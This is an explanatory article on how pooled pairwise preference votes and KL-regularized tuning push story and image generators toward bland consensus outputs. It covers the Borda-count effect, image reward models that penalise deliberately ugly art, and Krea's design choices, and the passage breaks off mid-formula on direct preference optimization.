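# Training creative AI models for one average reader or for many different readers

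## How votes between pairs become one score, and what the score leaves out

Creative AI models, or generators, write stories or make images from a short written request called a prompt. A generator first learns from a very large collection of existing text or pictures, after which it can imitate almost any style, good or bad. Developers then tune it toward outputs that people like. A computer can't check whether a story is good the way it can check the solution to an equation, so developers show someone two outputs for the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the generator toward whatever tends to win. This process is called preference tuning, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

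The choices come from many people, who disagree about stories. Developers usually pool all the choices into one score, as if a single reader had made them, and tune the generator to please that reader. Critics say pooling makes the output bland and neglects minority tastes. Defenders reply that it works and requires few resources.

### From a vote to a tuned generator

Preference tuning relies on judging being easier than writing. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish that two chatbots wrote in February 2025. Most people can say which poem they prefer, even though few could write a better one on demand. Some developers also ask how strongly the person prefers it, on a five- or eight-point scale, but according to Lambert almost everyone reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

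From these votes developers fit a reward model, which gives any output a score. The standard recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The chance that output A beats output B depends only on the difference between their scores r:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores mean an even contest. A lead of 1 gives A about a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the observed votes most probable, by minimizing this loss over all votes:

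Loss = −Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

A vote that the model had given a 90% chance adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one it had given a 10% chance adds about 2.3, so training changes the scores mostly in response to votes the model had rated unlikely. In practice the reward model is a neural network that takes in the prompt and the output, which lets it score stories that nobody has voted on. Developers fit a pooled reward model to everyone's votes together, with no record of who cast them. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the utility function of a "mythical user". For fiction, this imaginary person can be called the consensus reader.

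The last step trains the generator to score high. Unchecked, it would drift into whatever odd text happens to get a high score, so developers add a KL penalty, which keeps the tuned model close to its starting model. Write π(y) for the share of the time that the tuned model produces output y, and π_ref(y) for the starting model's share. Training maximizes

average score − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the tuned model's outputs, and β is the strength of the penalty. The problem has an exact solution:

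π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to": we multiply each starting share by exp(r/β), then rescale the shares so that they add up to one. This solution maximizes the quantity above because that quantity equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and the solution, and the divergence is smallest when the two are equal. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if a tuned model has lost its variety, the training algorithm need not have malfunctioned, because the target may have had almost no variety.

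### A safe story and two polarizing ones

Suppose a generator can answer a prompt with three stories. S is safe, meaning competent, pleasant and a little familiar. P and Q are polarizing, with some readers rating them very high and others very low. The readers rank the three stories as follows.

| Share of readers | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | P | S | Q |
| 45% | Q | S | P |
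| 5% | S | P | Q |
| 5% | S | Q | P |

A first place is worth 1 to a reader, a second place 0.5 and a third place 0.

When the readers vote on pairs, S beats P by 55% to 45%, because the admirers of Q and the small group that likes S best all prefer S to P. S beats Q by the same margin, because the admirers of P and the same small group prefer S to Q. P and Q tie. A score of 0 for P and Q and ln(0.55/0.45), about 0.20, for S reproduces all three results exactly. The pooled reward model therefore ranks S first, although S is the favorite of only one reader in ten. On the values just given, this ranking is correct on average, since S has a mean value of 0.55, against 0.475 for P and for Q.

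Small leads, such as 55 to 45, are normal. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Arena, a website where the public votes between answers from anonymous AI models, the top-ranked model won only 58% of its contests with the model in 20th place.

Tuning does not leave the lead thin. Suppose the starting model writes each story a third of the time. The formula for the tuned model then gives these shares:

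| β | S | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| 0.05 | 96.5% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The rows have the same votes and scores and differ only in β. The ratio of S to P is (0.55/0.45) raised to the power 1/β, so halving β squares the ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues mention 0.001 as an example of a low setting, at which effectively only one solution remains.

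Aggregation, the fitting of one score to everybody's votes, put the compromise first, and optimization, the training against that score, then removed the rest. A developer who dislikes the outcome has to know which step caused it, because the remedies differ. Raising β brings P and Q back, but S still ranks first, and the generator gives P and Q to readers who hate them as often as to readers who love them. Even with a better score, a generator trained with a very low β would still write a single story almost every time.

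The average doesn't show how much changes for individual readers. Tuning at β = 0.05 raises the mean value from 0.50 to 0.547 but lowers a reader's chance of getting a personal favorite from about 33% to about 11%.

The tuned model's output also depends on the starting model. P and Q have equal scores, so tuning doesn't change the ratio between them. If the starting model writes P 99 times for every Q, the tuned model does too, even though readers are evenly split. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this effect preference collapse, in which the model could discard minority opinions completely.

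### Why the compromise wins

The result for S is an instance of a general rule. When readers compare all pairs equally often, a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the other options on average. S beats its rivals 55% of the time. P beats S 45% of the time and Q 50% of the time, which averages to 47.5%, and Q does the same. (These figures match the mean values above because 1, 0.5 and 0 are also the fractions of rivals that a first, second or third place beats.)

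The proof starts at the minimum of the loss, where a small change in any one score makes no difference to the loss. This means that the number of wins the scores predict for each story equals the number it actually got. If we count a story's contest with itself as a tie, all stories face the same opponents. The predicted number of wins then rises with a story's score, so a story with more actual wins must have a higher score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying identity to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. The identity carries over to direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut that tunes the generator on the votes without a separate reward model.

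In an election, Borda's rule rewards options that hardly anyone objects to, and Halpern and colleagues repeat the classic complaint that it can favor the bland over the distinctive. Blandness in AI writing has other causes too, but Borda's rule can cause it even when every vote is honest and careful.

The theorem assumes unlimited votes and a separate, freely adjustable score for every output. A neural network has to score millions of outputs with one set of parameters, and it can make stranger errors. Halpern and colleagues describe constructed cases in which a simple reward model ranks one response below another even though every annotator prefers it.

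The other condition, that every pair is compared equally often, frequently fails. This would do no harm in the three-story example, because one set of scores fits every pair exactly and so remains the best fit however often each pair comes up. When no set of scores fits every pair, the best fit puts its errors on the pairs that readers seldom see, because errors there add least to the total error.

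Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three responses, here called X, Y and Z. Half the users value them at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half at 3, 9 and 4. Y beats X very slightly more often than it loses, but X wins about 57% of the time against Z, while Y wins only about 52%. Increasing Z's share of the comparisons therefore helps X more than Y. Y ranks first when Z makes up 2% of the responses in the comparisons, but X ranks first at 4%, even though users' preferences haven't changed. The same researchers also examined 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They found 306 in which a different mix of comparisons could change the Borda ranking of the answers, and 136 in which it could change the winner.

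So far, the developer has drawn the two members of each pair independently. The scores then still follow a Borda count, weighted so that frequent opponents count for more. If the choice of one member depends on the other, Gölz and colleagues see no obvious way to link the scores to Borda, and they show that the loss in average value can grow without limit. Lopsided comparisons are likely because generators tend to produce many versions of the same few ideas. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, tested the effect of such repetition with text from a small OpenAI model. When they added near-copies of some responses, the scores for art and romance changed significantly. They propose giving responses that resemble many others less weight in the training loss, which kept the scores steady in the same test.

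### What the votes never contained

Most obviously, the score leaves out how strongly readers prefer one story to another. A reader who loves P and a reader who slightly prefers it cast the same vote. If the admirers of P and Q find S only tolerable, so that a second place is worth 0.2 instead of 0.5, the average value of S falls to 0.28, while the averages for P and Q drop only slightly, to 0.46. The votes don't change, so S still wins. Whenever a second place is worth less than about 0.41, the pooled score ranks S first even though it has the lowest average value of the three stories.

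Shirali and colleagues give a closely similar example in which users answer with some randomness, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. A third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the last third slightly prefer a medium length. Long and short summaries each have a higher average value than medium ones (1.33 against 1), but medium summaries win about 50.3% of the votes against either.

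Siththaranjan and colleagues explain that the Borda count in effect replaces each person's value for an output with its rank among all the outputs before averaging, which shrinks very strong likes and dislikes. They also identify a condition under which pooling does recover the order of average values: people's departures from the average must be independent and follow the same pattern for every output. Polarizing works don't meet this condition, because opinion about P varies far more than opinion about S.

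Gölz and colleagues measure the loss as a ratio, the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves. If a user choosing between their most and least favorite outputs would pick the least favorite 1% of the time, the best guarantee for any method that uses one anonymous vote per user is a ratio of about 2.3. For a pooled score with no KL penalty, their guarantee is about 5.5. With the penalty, the worst cases are exponentially worse. These results describe contrived worst cases and are not estimates for fiction. They show that the problem lies partly in the votes, since even the best method cannot guarantee a ratio of 1.

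Pooling also discards which votes came from the same reader. P and Q tie, which can mean that everyone is indifferent or that two camps disagree completely, and anonymous votes look identical in both cases. Sometimes a single score cannot even represent the group's majority choices. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, recall the old voting paradox in which a third of people rank three options 1-2-3, a third 2-3-1 and a third 3-1-2. Two thirds then prefer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1, so no set of three scores can match all three majorities.

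### The case for pooling

With all that said, pooling is a sensible default, and for many purposes it is the right choice.

Pooling readers' votes is cheap because the model uses every vote for the same score and needs no information about who voted. Splitting the votes among a hundred kinds of reader would leave each kind with, on average, a hundredth of the evidence, and collecting more votes is expensive. Lambert puts a typical contract for several batches of human preference data at around $500,000, and the buyer often throws out much of the early batches.

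A narrow lead takes many votes to confirm. With 100 votes on S against P, the 55% has a standard error of about five points, and S could easily lose by chance. With 10,000 votes, the error is half a point. A large number of votes also compensates for careless voting. If a fifth of all votes were coin flips, S's share would fall from 55% to 54%, and the order of the stories would not change. A model of one reader is built on that reader's few votes, so it lacks this protection against chance and carelessness.

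Readers also agree on much of what makes a story good. Those who disagree about P and Q will mostly agree that a main character's name should not change by mistake halfway through. Halpern and colleagues, whose survey is mostly about the failures of pooling, acknowledge that it has worked well in practice where evaluators largely agree.

There is also a democratic argument for S, which beats each rival by a majority. Xiao and colleagues prove that RLHF gives the highest score to such an option, where one exists, under conditions they consider common in real data, chiefly that each pair gets a single vote. Where several people vote on the same pair, they recommend keeping only the majority's verdict, which secures the same result. However, a 55% win then looks the same as a 95% win, so the lead of S no longer reflects how divided the readers were. S is also nobody's last choice. At β = 0.05,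 the chance that a reader gets the story they like least drops from one in three to under 2%, which matters to a company whose customers leave after a bad story. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who criticize careless pooling, concede that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

If second place is worth 0.5, a developer who knows nothing about the reader cannot do better than S. An even mixture of P and Q has a mean value of only 0.475, so variety by itself does not help a reader who receives one story at random.

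Giving readers some choice helps a great deal. If each reader sees P and Q side by side and takes the better one, the mean value is 0.95, compared with 1 if every reader gets their favorite. Getting most of the way to that takes very little information. One earlier vote, linked to the reader who cast it, resolves most of the uncertainty that the pooled score leaves about that reader's preferences. Across all readers, S beats Q 55% of the time. Among readers who have already chosen P over S, S beats Q every time, but among those who chose S over P, it does so only 18% of the time.

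Four alternatives to the pooled score make use of this. A distributional reward model, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed and tested on chatbot data, predicts a range of scores for each output instead of one number, so a polarizing story gets a wider range than a safe one. Developers can also sort readers into groups and train a separate reward head (a scoring output on a shared model) for each group. A reader code is a short list of numbers that represents one reader's taste and adjusts the shared reward model to that reader. With steering, users shape the output at the time of use through instructions, samples, reference images or settings.

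## Image reward models and art that is meant to be ugly

Developers who tune an image generator can download a pooled reward model instead of collecting votes themselves. Four well-known ones, ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3, appeared between April 2023 and August 2025. Each learned its scores from votes between pairs of images, using the Bradley-Terry loss or a close relative of it. Developers use these scores both to train generators and to compare finished ones, so a bias in one scorer can reach many models.

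All four scorers began as networks that already linked pictures with words. PickScore and HPSv2 are tuned versions of CLIP, ImageReward is a tuned version of BLIP, and HPSv3 uses Qwen2-VL, a larger vision-language model. CLIP and BLIP measure how well a picture matches a caption, without any training on votes.

### Who voted, and on what instructions

| Scorer | Voters | Votes on pairs | Screening |
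|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Annotators from a labeling company | 136,892 | Entry test for agreement with the researchers and other annotators; inspectors checked every annotation |
| PickScore | 4,375 users of a web app, judging images for their own prompts | 583,747 | Bans for explicit content or implausibly fast voting |
| HPSv2 | 50 contractors, with 7 more checking their work | 798,090 | Trial task of 300 groups of images, then spot checks |
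| HPSv3 | Hired annotators, 9 to 19 per pair, plus votes from older collections | About 1.5 million | Entry test for agreement with professional artists; only high-agreement pairs from the new votes |

The people whose votes trained PickScore were making pictures they wanted. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes an app in which a user typed a prompt, saw two images and chose one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the losing image with a new one. A user who asked for a grim picture could vote for the grimmer result.

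The hired annotators followed written rules to judge images made from other people's prompts. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, told annotators that realism and harmlessness usually matter more than a match with the prompt, and that a picture causing "psychological discomfort" counts as harmful. They also list departures from average or mainstream taste among the faults of image generators that need correcting. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, told annotators to put the better-looking image first even if the other one fits the prompt better. They also had ChatGPT strip most style words from the users' prompts, so fewer votes were on requests for a particular style. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, asked annotators to weigh detail, artistry and beauty as well as the match with the text.

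### What a filter for agreement removes

HPSv3 had the strictest screening. Twenty professional artists labeled 600 pairs, and candidate annotators had to match their answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. Ma and colleagues report that 88.95% of their annotators were between 18 and 40, and that the largest group, 38.65%, was between 21 and 30. Elsewhere they say they did not collect ages, which seems to contradict these figures. They trained only on pairs with a confidence score of at least 95%. This score differs from the share of annotators who agreed, since a pair on which 8 of 9 agreed scored 98%.

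The aim was to get reliable labels, but such a rule also discards pairs on which people honestly disagree. Suppose it keeps a pair when at least eight of nine voters agree. A pair on which 95% of people agree will pass about 93% of the time. A pair that splits people 55 to 45, like S and P in the three-story example, will pass less than 5% of the time. If the rule instead uses 19 voters and allows at most one dissenter, the 55 to 45 pair will pass about once in 5,000 times.

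The few divided pairs that survive also overstate the preference for S. By chance, S gets eight or nine of the nine votes about four times as often as P does, so S wins 81% of the surviving pairs instead of 55%. The gap between their scores grows from 0.20 to about 1.44, which affects the tuned generator as much as dividing β by seven. Pairs that include P survive more easily when nearly everyone dislikes the other image, for example because it is badly distorted. The scorer can learn from these pairs that P beats failures, but it gets almost no evidence that many people prefer P to S.

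Some evidence suggests that unconventional pictures suffer most. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 finding about AVA, a collection of 255,530 photographs from an online contest, each with about 210 ratings. AVA's makers found that the photographs with the widest spread of ratings tended to be "non-conventional", for example in their photographic technique.

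The 95% rule applied only to the new comparisons, which made up 652,000 of HPSv3's 1.52 million training pairs. The rest were votes from the PickScore and ImageReward collections, choices by Midjourney users, and HPSv2 pairs that a separate filtering model had selected. HPSv3 predicts a mean and a spread for each image, so it is a distributional reward model in form. But Ma and colleagues use the spread to allow for annotators' uncertainty and mistakes, and the filter leaves little real disagreement for the model to learn.

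### Asking for an ugly picture

In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scorers reward a picture for being ugly when the prompt asks for it. They started with 300 captions of everyday scenes and the annotation guide for VisionReward, another image scorer. The guide describes what counts as bad in lighting, color, detail and other respects. An AI model, Qwen3-VL, combined each caption with two to four of these descriptions to produce prompts for blurred, gloomy or clashing pictures. Ten generators then made one image from each plain caption and one from each altered prompt.

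Each scorer was given both images and the altered prompt, and had to score the image that fitted the prompt better higher than the other. Qwen3-VL decided which image fitted better, and the researchers dropped ties. Its ratings agreed well with those of human raters (a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers tested seven scorers, including untuned CLIP and BLIP, and added the original HPS for comparison.

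| Scorer | Source of its votes | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | None | 0.965 | 0.888 |
| CLIP | None | 0.913 | 0.810 |
| PickScore | Users | 0.851 | 0.713 |
| HPS, the predecessor of HPSv2 | Users | 0.835 | 0.650 |
| ImageReward | Hired annotators | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| MPS | Hired annotators | 0.706 | 0.580 |
| HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2 | Hired annotators | 0.565 | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | Mostly hired annotators | 0.381 | 0.385 |

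HPSv3 was wrong more often than right. When one prompt asked for a dim, noisy picture, it scored the clean image 11.56 and the image that followed the request 0.17. BLIP's result shows that the prompts were simple enough for a small model to match with the right picture.

Accuracy overstates how well some of these scorers perform. The paper's other statistics imply that the ugly image was the correct answer in nearly every pair, so a scorer that always chose it would have had almost perfect accuracy. AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance, does not reward always choosing the ugly image. HPSv3 still ranks last on AUROC, but ImageReward is level with PickScore. Small differences in AUROC mean little here because it depends on the few pairs in which the plain image was correct.

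The design has two weaknesses. First, Qwen3-VL both wrote the prompts and judged the images. When the researchers tried GPT-5-Chat as a second judge, it agreed with Qwen3-VL on only 85% of pairs, about as often as PickScore did, though they lowered its figure by counting its ties as votes for the plain image. Second, the prompts came from descriptions of what annotators should mark down, so a scorer trained on similar instructions was likely to fail. An artist who wanted an unsettling picture would probably ask for it differently.

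A smaller test avoids both problems. Guo and colleagues generated pictures of happy faces and edited them to show anger, fear or sadness, trying to leave everything else unchanged. The edit determines the correct answer. When the prompt specified anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face higher only 19% of the time, compared with 70% for HPSv2, 55% for ImageReward and 96% for BLIP. It scored the correct face higher 32% of the time for fear and 44% for sadness. The reported results for this test omit PickScore.

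The researchers also tested real photographs. AI models selected 2,928 pictures from AVA with deliberate blur, grain, harsh exposure or similar effects, and wrote two captions for each, one that mentioned the effect and one that left it out. A generator made a clean image from the second caption. Although the prompt asked for the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean image an average of 5.90 points higher than the photograph. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap predicts that the clean image would win more than 99% of votes. The gap was 13.2 points for pictures that imitate worn film and similar analog damage. Part of the gap may have a cause other than the effects, since an image made from a caption can match the caption's content more closely than the original photograph does.

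Guo and colleagues report that Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scores 5.23 on HPSv3, while polished AI images typically score 10 to 15. The poster for the paper, *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Artistic Expression* (2026), also lists Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* at 1.73 and a landscape at −4.28. About 10,000 paintings from a research collection average 5.86, which would rank tenth of twelve on HPSv3's own leaderboard of image generators.

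These scores are weaker evidence than the photographs because *The Scream* and a polished AI portrait have different prompts, while each photograph was scored against the same prompt as its clean counterpart. HPSv3 learned from votes on pairs of images that shared a prompt. Adding 5 points to the score of every image for one prompt would leave its training loss unchanged, so the votes do not determine how scores for different prompts compare.

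### What happened to a generator

A biased scorer matters most when a generator learns from it. DanceFlux is a version of the open image generator Flux Dev, trained by reinforcement learning to score high on HPSv2.1 and on CLIP's measure of fit with the prompt. For about 64% of the altered prompts, its image followed the request for ugliness no better than the image it had made from the plain caption. The request lowered the HPSv3 score of Flux Dev's images by 3.2 points on average but that of DanceFlux's by only 1.1. (FLUX.1 Krea, from the same family, showed the largest drop of the group, at 4.4.)

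The same problem appeared in the faces DanceFlux generated. Guo and colleagues wrote 30 neutral prompts, inserted one of four emotions into each, and had BLIP rate how clearly the face showed it. Ratings for happy faces rose from 0.50 with Flux Dev to 0.61 with DanceFlux, but ratings for angry faces fell from 0.51 to 0.27. Ratings for fearful and sad faces also fell. This happened even though DanceFlux was rewarded during training for matching the prompt.

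### Why PickScore did better than HPSv3

All six preference-trained scorers in the table were trained on pooled preferences, but their accuracy ranges from 0.381 to 0.851, so pooling alone cannot explain HPSv3's failure.

A pooled scorer can in principle handle an unusual request very well, because the prompt is one of its inputs. If voters reward images that follow gloomy prompts, the scorer will rate gloomy images highly when the prompt asks for them. This also limits what we can conclude from PickScore's good result, because Guo and colleagues tested obedience to a taste that the user had spelled out. PickScore still gives an image the same score for two users who type the same words but want different pictures.

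Filtering for agreement may well have hurt HPSv3, but it cannot be the full explanation. Only one annotator ranked each group of training images for HPSv2, so there was no agreement to filter for, and its successor HPSv2.1 still scored only 0.565. The instruction to put looks before the prompt fits that result better. PickScore and the original HPS were the most accurate of the tuned scorers, and their training votes came from users of image generators who had no such instruction. However, Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes favored a prettier image over one that followed the prompt more closely, and it did worse here than untuned CLIP.

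Users' votes do not guarantee a good result either, since about a third of HPSv3's training pairs came from users. The scorers differ in so many ways (voters, instructions, filters, image sources, networks) that the table cannot show which difference matters most. Ma and colleagues have already trained HPSv3's network separately on the votes behind HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore. Testing those versions on the ugly prompts would separate the effect of the votes from that of the network, and testing a version trained without the 95% rule would show the effect of the filter.

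The usual way of checking scorers would not have revealed the problem, because HPSv3 predicts votes better than the other three scorers on all four test sets that Ma and colleagues used.

Guo and colleagues also tested a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that other researchers had trained against PickScore. It showed no significant drop in how often it followed the ugly prompts, whereas DanceFlux showed a large one. Its pictures did become more conventional, with an average HPSv3 score of 10.7 on the ugly prompts, compared with 6.5 for the base model. The two generators had different base models and training methods, so the comparison between them is only suggestive.

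### Is a pleasing default good enough?

Guo and colleagues reject the objection that blur and bad lighting are technical flaws. They argue that only lack of clarity could pass for a flaw, that photographers use even blur on purpose, and that the other traits in their prompts are choices of style or emotion. They accept that a company's system may follow majority taste when a user expresses no preference, but say that it must follow an explicit request.

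The disagreement is much smaller than the paper's term "aesthetic authoritarianism" suggests, because a developer can keep the pleasing default and still produce ugly images on request. At least one generator, Google's Nano Banana, already does both. It made conventionally attractive pictures from the plain captions, and its HPSv3 score fell by 9.4 points when the prompt asked for ugliness, the largest drop of the ten generators.

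Guo and colleagues also fear a longer-term effect, which they call reversed alignment. A user who asks for decay or grief and keeps getting glossy images may conclude that glossy is correct and stop asking. The poster describes a similar effect on the public, in which polished images fill people's feeds, viewers come to regard them as normal, and their votes train the next scorer. The experiments measured models, not users, so they do not show that either effect occurs. Guo and colleagues call for a control over how strongly general taste applies, a wider range of annotators, and openness about what a model is optimizing.

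### The scorer that chose the training pictures

Taste can also shape a model before any preference tuning. In 2022, LAION, a non-profit that publishes datasets for AI training, released a scorer that rates pictures for beauty on a scale from 1 to 10. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on images that this scorer had selected. A KL penalty cannot correct a bias introduced at this stage, because the starting model has already learned from the selected images.

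The scorer does not take the prompt as input, so its score cannot account for whether someone wanted an ugly picture. When Kirstain and colleagues used it to predict their users' choices, it did no better than chance.

Taylor and colleagues ran the scorer on 81,444 works from the online art encyclopedia WikiArt, using 6.5, a common threshold among researchers, as the mark of high quality. Of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, 208 scored at least 6.5, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso and none by Warhol or Dalí. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached even 6. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, 177 reached 6.5, mostly oil paintings, watercolors and Japanese woodblock prints. No African, Islamic or Egyptian work did. Part of that gap may reflect medium more than culture, since the scorer gives higher scores to flat, figurative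 pictures and many of the museum's objects are three-dimensional.

The bias extended beyond art. In LAION's own collection, images were more likely than chance to pass the 6.5 mark if their captions mentioned women, and less likely if they mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people.

Some of this comes from how the scorer was built. About 60% of its training images were the AVA photographs. Two small groups of AI enthusiasts rated the rest, often with only one rating per image. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the scorer alone, and said in a video that he chose the network and the mix of data by looking at the results and by personal taste. He also averaged each AVA photograph's ratings, so the training data no longer showed which photographs viewers had disagreed about.

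Taylor and colleagues propose measures that describe a picture without ranking it, rather than a better universal beauty score. They suggest that this scorer would be more honestly labeled a measure of photorealism. A developer could then state which qualities a model favors, and an artist could choose a model accordingly. The researchers doubt that companies will want to do this, because admitting that different models suit different purposes makes it harder to advertise one as the best.

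## Krea: one team's taste, then a range of styles

At least one company has advertised its own taste, although Taylor and colleagues doubt that companies will admit to having one. Krea is a San Francisco company that makes AI tools for artists and designers. The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea* reports that Krea and Black Forest Labs, the developer of Flux, released an image generator called FLUX.1 Krea on July 31, 2025. The two companies promoted it as "opinionated". For Krea 2, released in June 2026, Krea wanted nearly the opposite, technology that felt "raw, flexible, unopinionated, and unconstrained".

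### The argument against an average taste

FLUX.1 Krea was meant to avoid the "AI look" of waxy skin, blurred backgrounds, bright colors and bland compositions. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on Krea's technical post, lists several causes of this look. Developers had concentrated on measurable abilities, such as counting objects and spelling words correctly, and relied on the same few image-scoring models, including LAION's, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2.

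Krea's third cause was the mixing of tastes. In its example, one user loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings. A developer could use either user's votes alone to tune a generator to do that style very well. If the developer merges both sets of votes, the generator leans too weakly toward either style to satisfy anyone. Krea applied this argument only to taste. It thought votes from many people helped with legible text and correct anatomy, because those have right answers.

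The two styles are like P and Q in the three-story example, where training amplified the small lead of S, the inoffensive story. Krea reported that mixed votes had the same effect on pictures, producing simple symmetrical compositions, soft textures and uniform coloring. This is the company's own observation, and the notes give no measurements.

The argument applies mainly to defaults, since someone who wants a minimalist drawing can ask for one. The two users' tastes conflict when they type the same prompt, such as "a portrait of a woman", but expect different pictures.

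### How FLUX.1 Krea learned one look

Krea wanted pretraining to cover as many styles as possible and to include bad pictures so that users could tell the model what to avoid. Later tuning would then narrow the range on purpose, although most researchers call this narrowing mode collapse and treat it as a fault.

The plan needed a base model that nobody had already tuned to a narrow range of styles. Krea used flux-dev-raw, an untuned relative of the public Flux Dev, according to *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, a software vendor's summary of the same post. Krea first trained it on hand-picked images, along with some made by Krea 1, the company's own closed model. It then did preference tuning with votes from people who knew the intended look. Fewer than a million images were enough for the tuning, and Krea found that careful selection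 mattered more than volume.

Krea still pooled all the votes to fit one standard and changed only who voted. If nine in ten of its voters prefer P to S, P's score is about 2.2 higher, whereas S led by 0.20 among the general public. Tuning therefore moves the generator much faster and in a different direction. HPSv3 also ended up with votes that mostly agreed, but it discarded the pairs that divided people, whereas Krea kept the contested choices and let a small group settle them.

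### Does the narrow taste work?

The release announcement, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, uses "opinionated" more loosely, to mean a model that offers "pleasant surprises" through diverse and interesting images. The company says people rated the model above earlier open generators and level with its own closed FLUX1.1 [pro], but publishes no data. A high average rating would in any case show that the look is popular, not that it serves a neglected taste.

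The best outside evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who tested image generators on prompts for deliberately ugly images. FLUX.1 Krea's HPSv3 score fell further than Flux Dev's and DanceFlux's. Because HPSv3 gives such images low scores, the larger drop suggests that FLUX.1 Krea followed the prompts more closely.

Two explanations fit this result. Krea's tuning may have taught the model to favor grain, dim light and other features that conventional scorers mark down. Or the result may come from flux-dev-raw, which had never learned to make everything attractive, in which case Krea mostly avoided spoiling it. Running the same prompts on flux-dev-raw would help show which explanation is right. A model doesn't need an opinionated taste to obey a prompt, though, since Google's Nano Banana had an even larger drop.

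Guo and colleagues also compared FLUX.1 Krea with DanceFlux on 20 pairs of images made from the same prompts, which asked for socially critical pictures. They judged that Krea kept the criticism and DanceFlux removed it by polishing the images. HPSv3 still scored the DanceFlux image higher in all 20 pairs, so a developer choosing between the models by that score would have rejected Krea, even though it followed the prompts.

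Why Try AI's *Hands-on with Krea 1*, a small comparison of the closed parent model with three competitors, was less flattering. Krea 1 did very well in a few niche cases but did not win consistently. Asked for a cat in a single unbroken line, it drew creatures that looked like a cross between an otter and a fox or a seal and a weasel. This was one prompt and one tester, but the result is roughly what one would expect from Krea's own argument for someone who loves minimalist drawings. Black Forest Labs' model card describes FLUX.1 Krea's focus as "aesthetic photography".

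### Krea 2 and the attempt to keep many styles

By 2026 Krea was focusing on users who don't yet know what they want. Lee, Millon and colleagues complain in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that image generators have converged on a narrow set of default looks. Lee (2026) illustrated this in a conference talk, *Training Krea 2*, with the prompt "burning skull". Four Krea 2 images differed widely, while four from a ChatGPT image model were similar orange skulls. Lee granted that each orange skull was acceptable and that such models are excellent for someone who wants a particular poster or birthday card. Krea chose the examples, so they illustrate its aim but are weaker evidence of how varied Krea 2's images usually are.

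The changes began with the pretraining data. The makers of Stable Diffusion had used LAION's scorer to select attractive images. Lee and colleagues instead removed duplicates, overrepresented subjects, images with troublesome artifacts, and images that automatic captioning kept describing badly. They did use aesthetic scores as the training resolution rose, but only to drop extremely poor images, never to show the model high-scoring ones more often. Lee said a stricter filter would lose images such as a picture from an old cathode-ray screen, which is a poor photograph but an excellent example of a style.

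Bad captions can also create an unwanted default. Many photographs of paintings include the frame and a white wall, but their captions don't mention either. The model then learns that "a painting" comes with a wall, and draws one for users who didn't ask for it. Krea removed such images, or used fewer of them, when it could not get the captions right.

The team also kept AI-generated images out of pretraining, because even a small share biased the output. Lee said that training on another model's images gives attractive results quickly, but the results also take on that model's look.

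Later in the process, the team again selected by taste, tuning the model on a small, hand-picked set of images they call highly aesthetic. They then did preference tuning, first on many synthetic pairs and then on human votes alone. Krea collected all these votes in house, from people who knew the model's strengths and quirks. Lee acknowledged that such comparisons make the model more opinionated.

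This stage exposed a weakness in direct preference optimization, the shortcut that skips the reward model. Its loss for each vote is

−log σ(β · [log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser))])

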